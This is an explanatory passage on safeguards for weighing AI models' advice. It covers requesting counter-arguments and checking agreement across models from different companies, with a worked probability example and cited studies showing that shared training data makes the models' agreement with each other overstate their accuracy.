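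Another safeguard is to ask for the strongest case against the conclusion, which can reveal a premise that the first explanation left out, such as the assumption about adding up seconds. But a model told to object will produce some objection, as with the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested. The strength of the case may depend on how much has been written for that side or on how well the model argues, which is Goldman's problem with debates. The resident should therefore look for a particular claim in the opposing case that would change a cell of the table if true, and then try to check it.

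The third safeguard is agreement between models from different companies. Suppose each of three models is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and both answers are equally likely at the start. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51.2%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. When they agree, they are right 98% of the time. Now suppose that on half of the questions all three repeat the same source from their training data, which is itself right 80% of the time, and that their errors are still independent on the other half. The chance that all three are right becomes 65.6%, and the chance that all three are wrong becomes 10.4%. When they agree, they are now right only 86% of the time, not much better than one model alone.

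Different companies' models learn from much of the same text, so some overlap of this kind is likely. In an astronomy pilot, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had people and models label the same cases and measured their agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two leading models from different companies gave the same label in 67 of 90 cases, a kappa of 0.60, while the human raters reached 0.17 with each other. But the models' kappa with the professional annotators was only about 0.2, so someone who took the models' agreement with each other as a sign of accuracy would have trusted them far too much.

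People can estimate this overlap on questions of fact by checking how often the models make the same mistake when the answer is known, but questions of value have no known answers to check against. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a panel of models applied written principles to various scenarios and disagreed in 85% of them about what counts as humanity's benefit. They argue that unanimity might have been more worrying, because it would have hidden that reasonable people read the principle differently. If three models all recommend that the town lower its speed limit, residents should ask each one how many injuries the lower limit would prevent and how many hours of delay would be acceptable per injury prevented.
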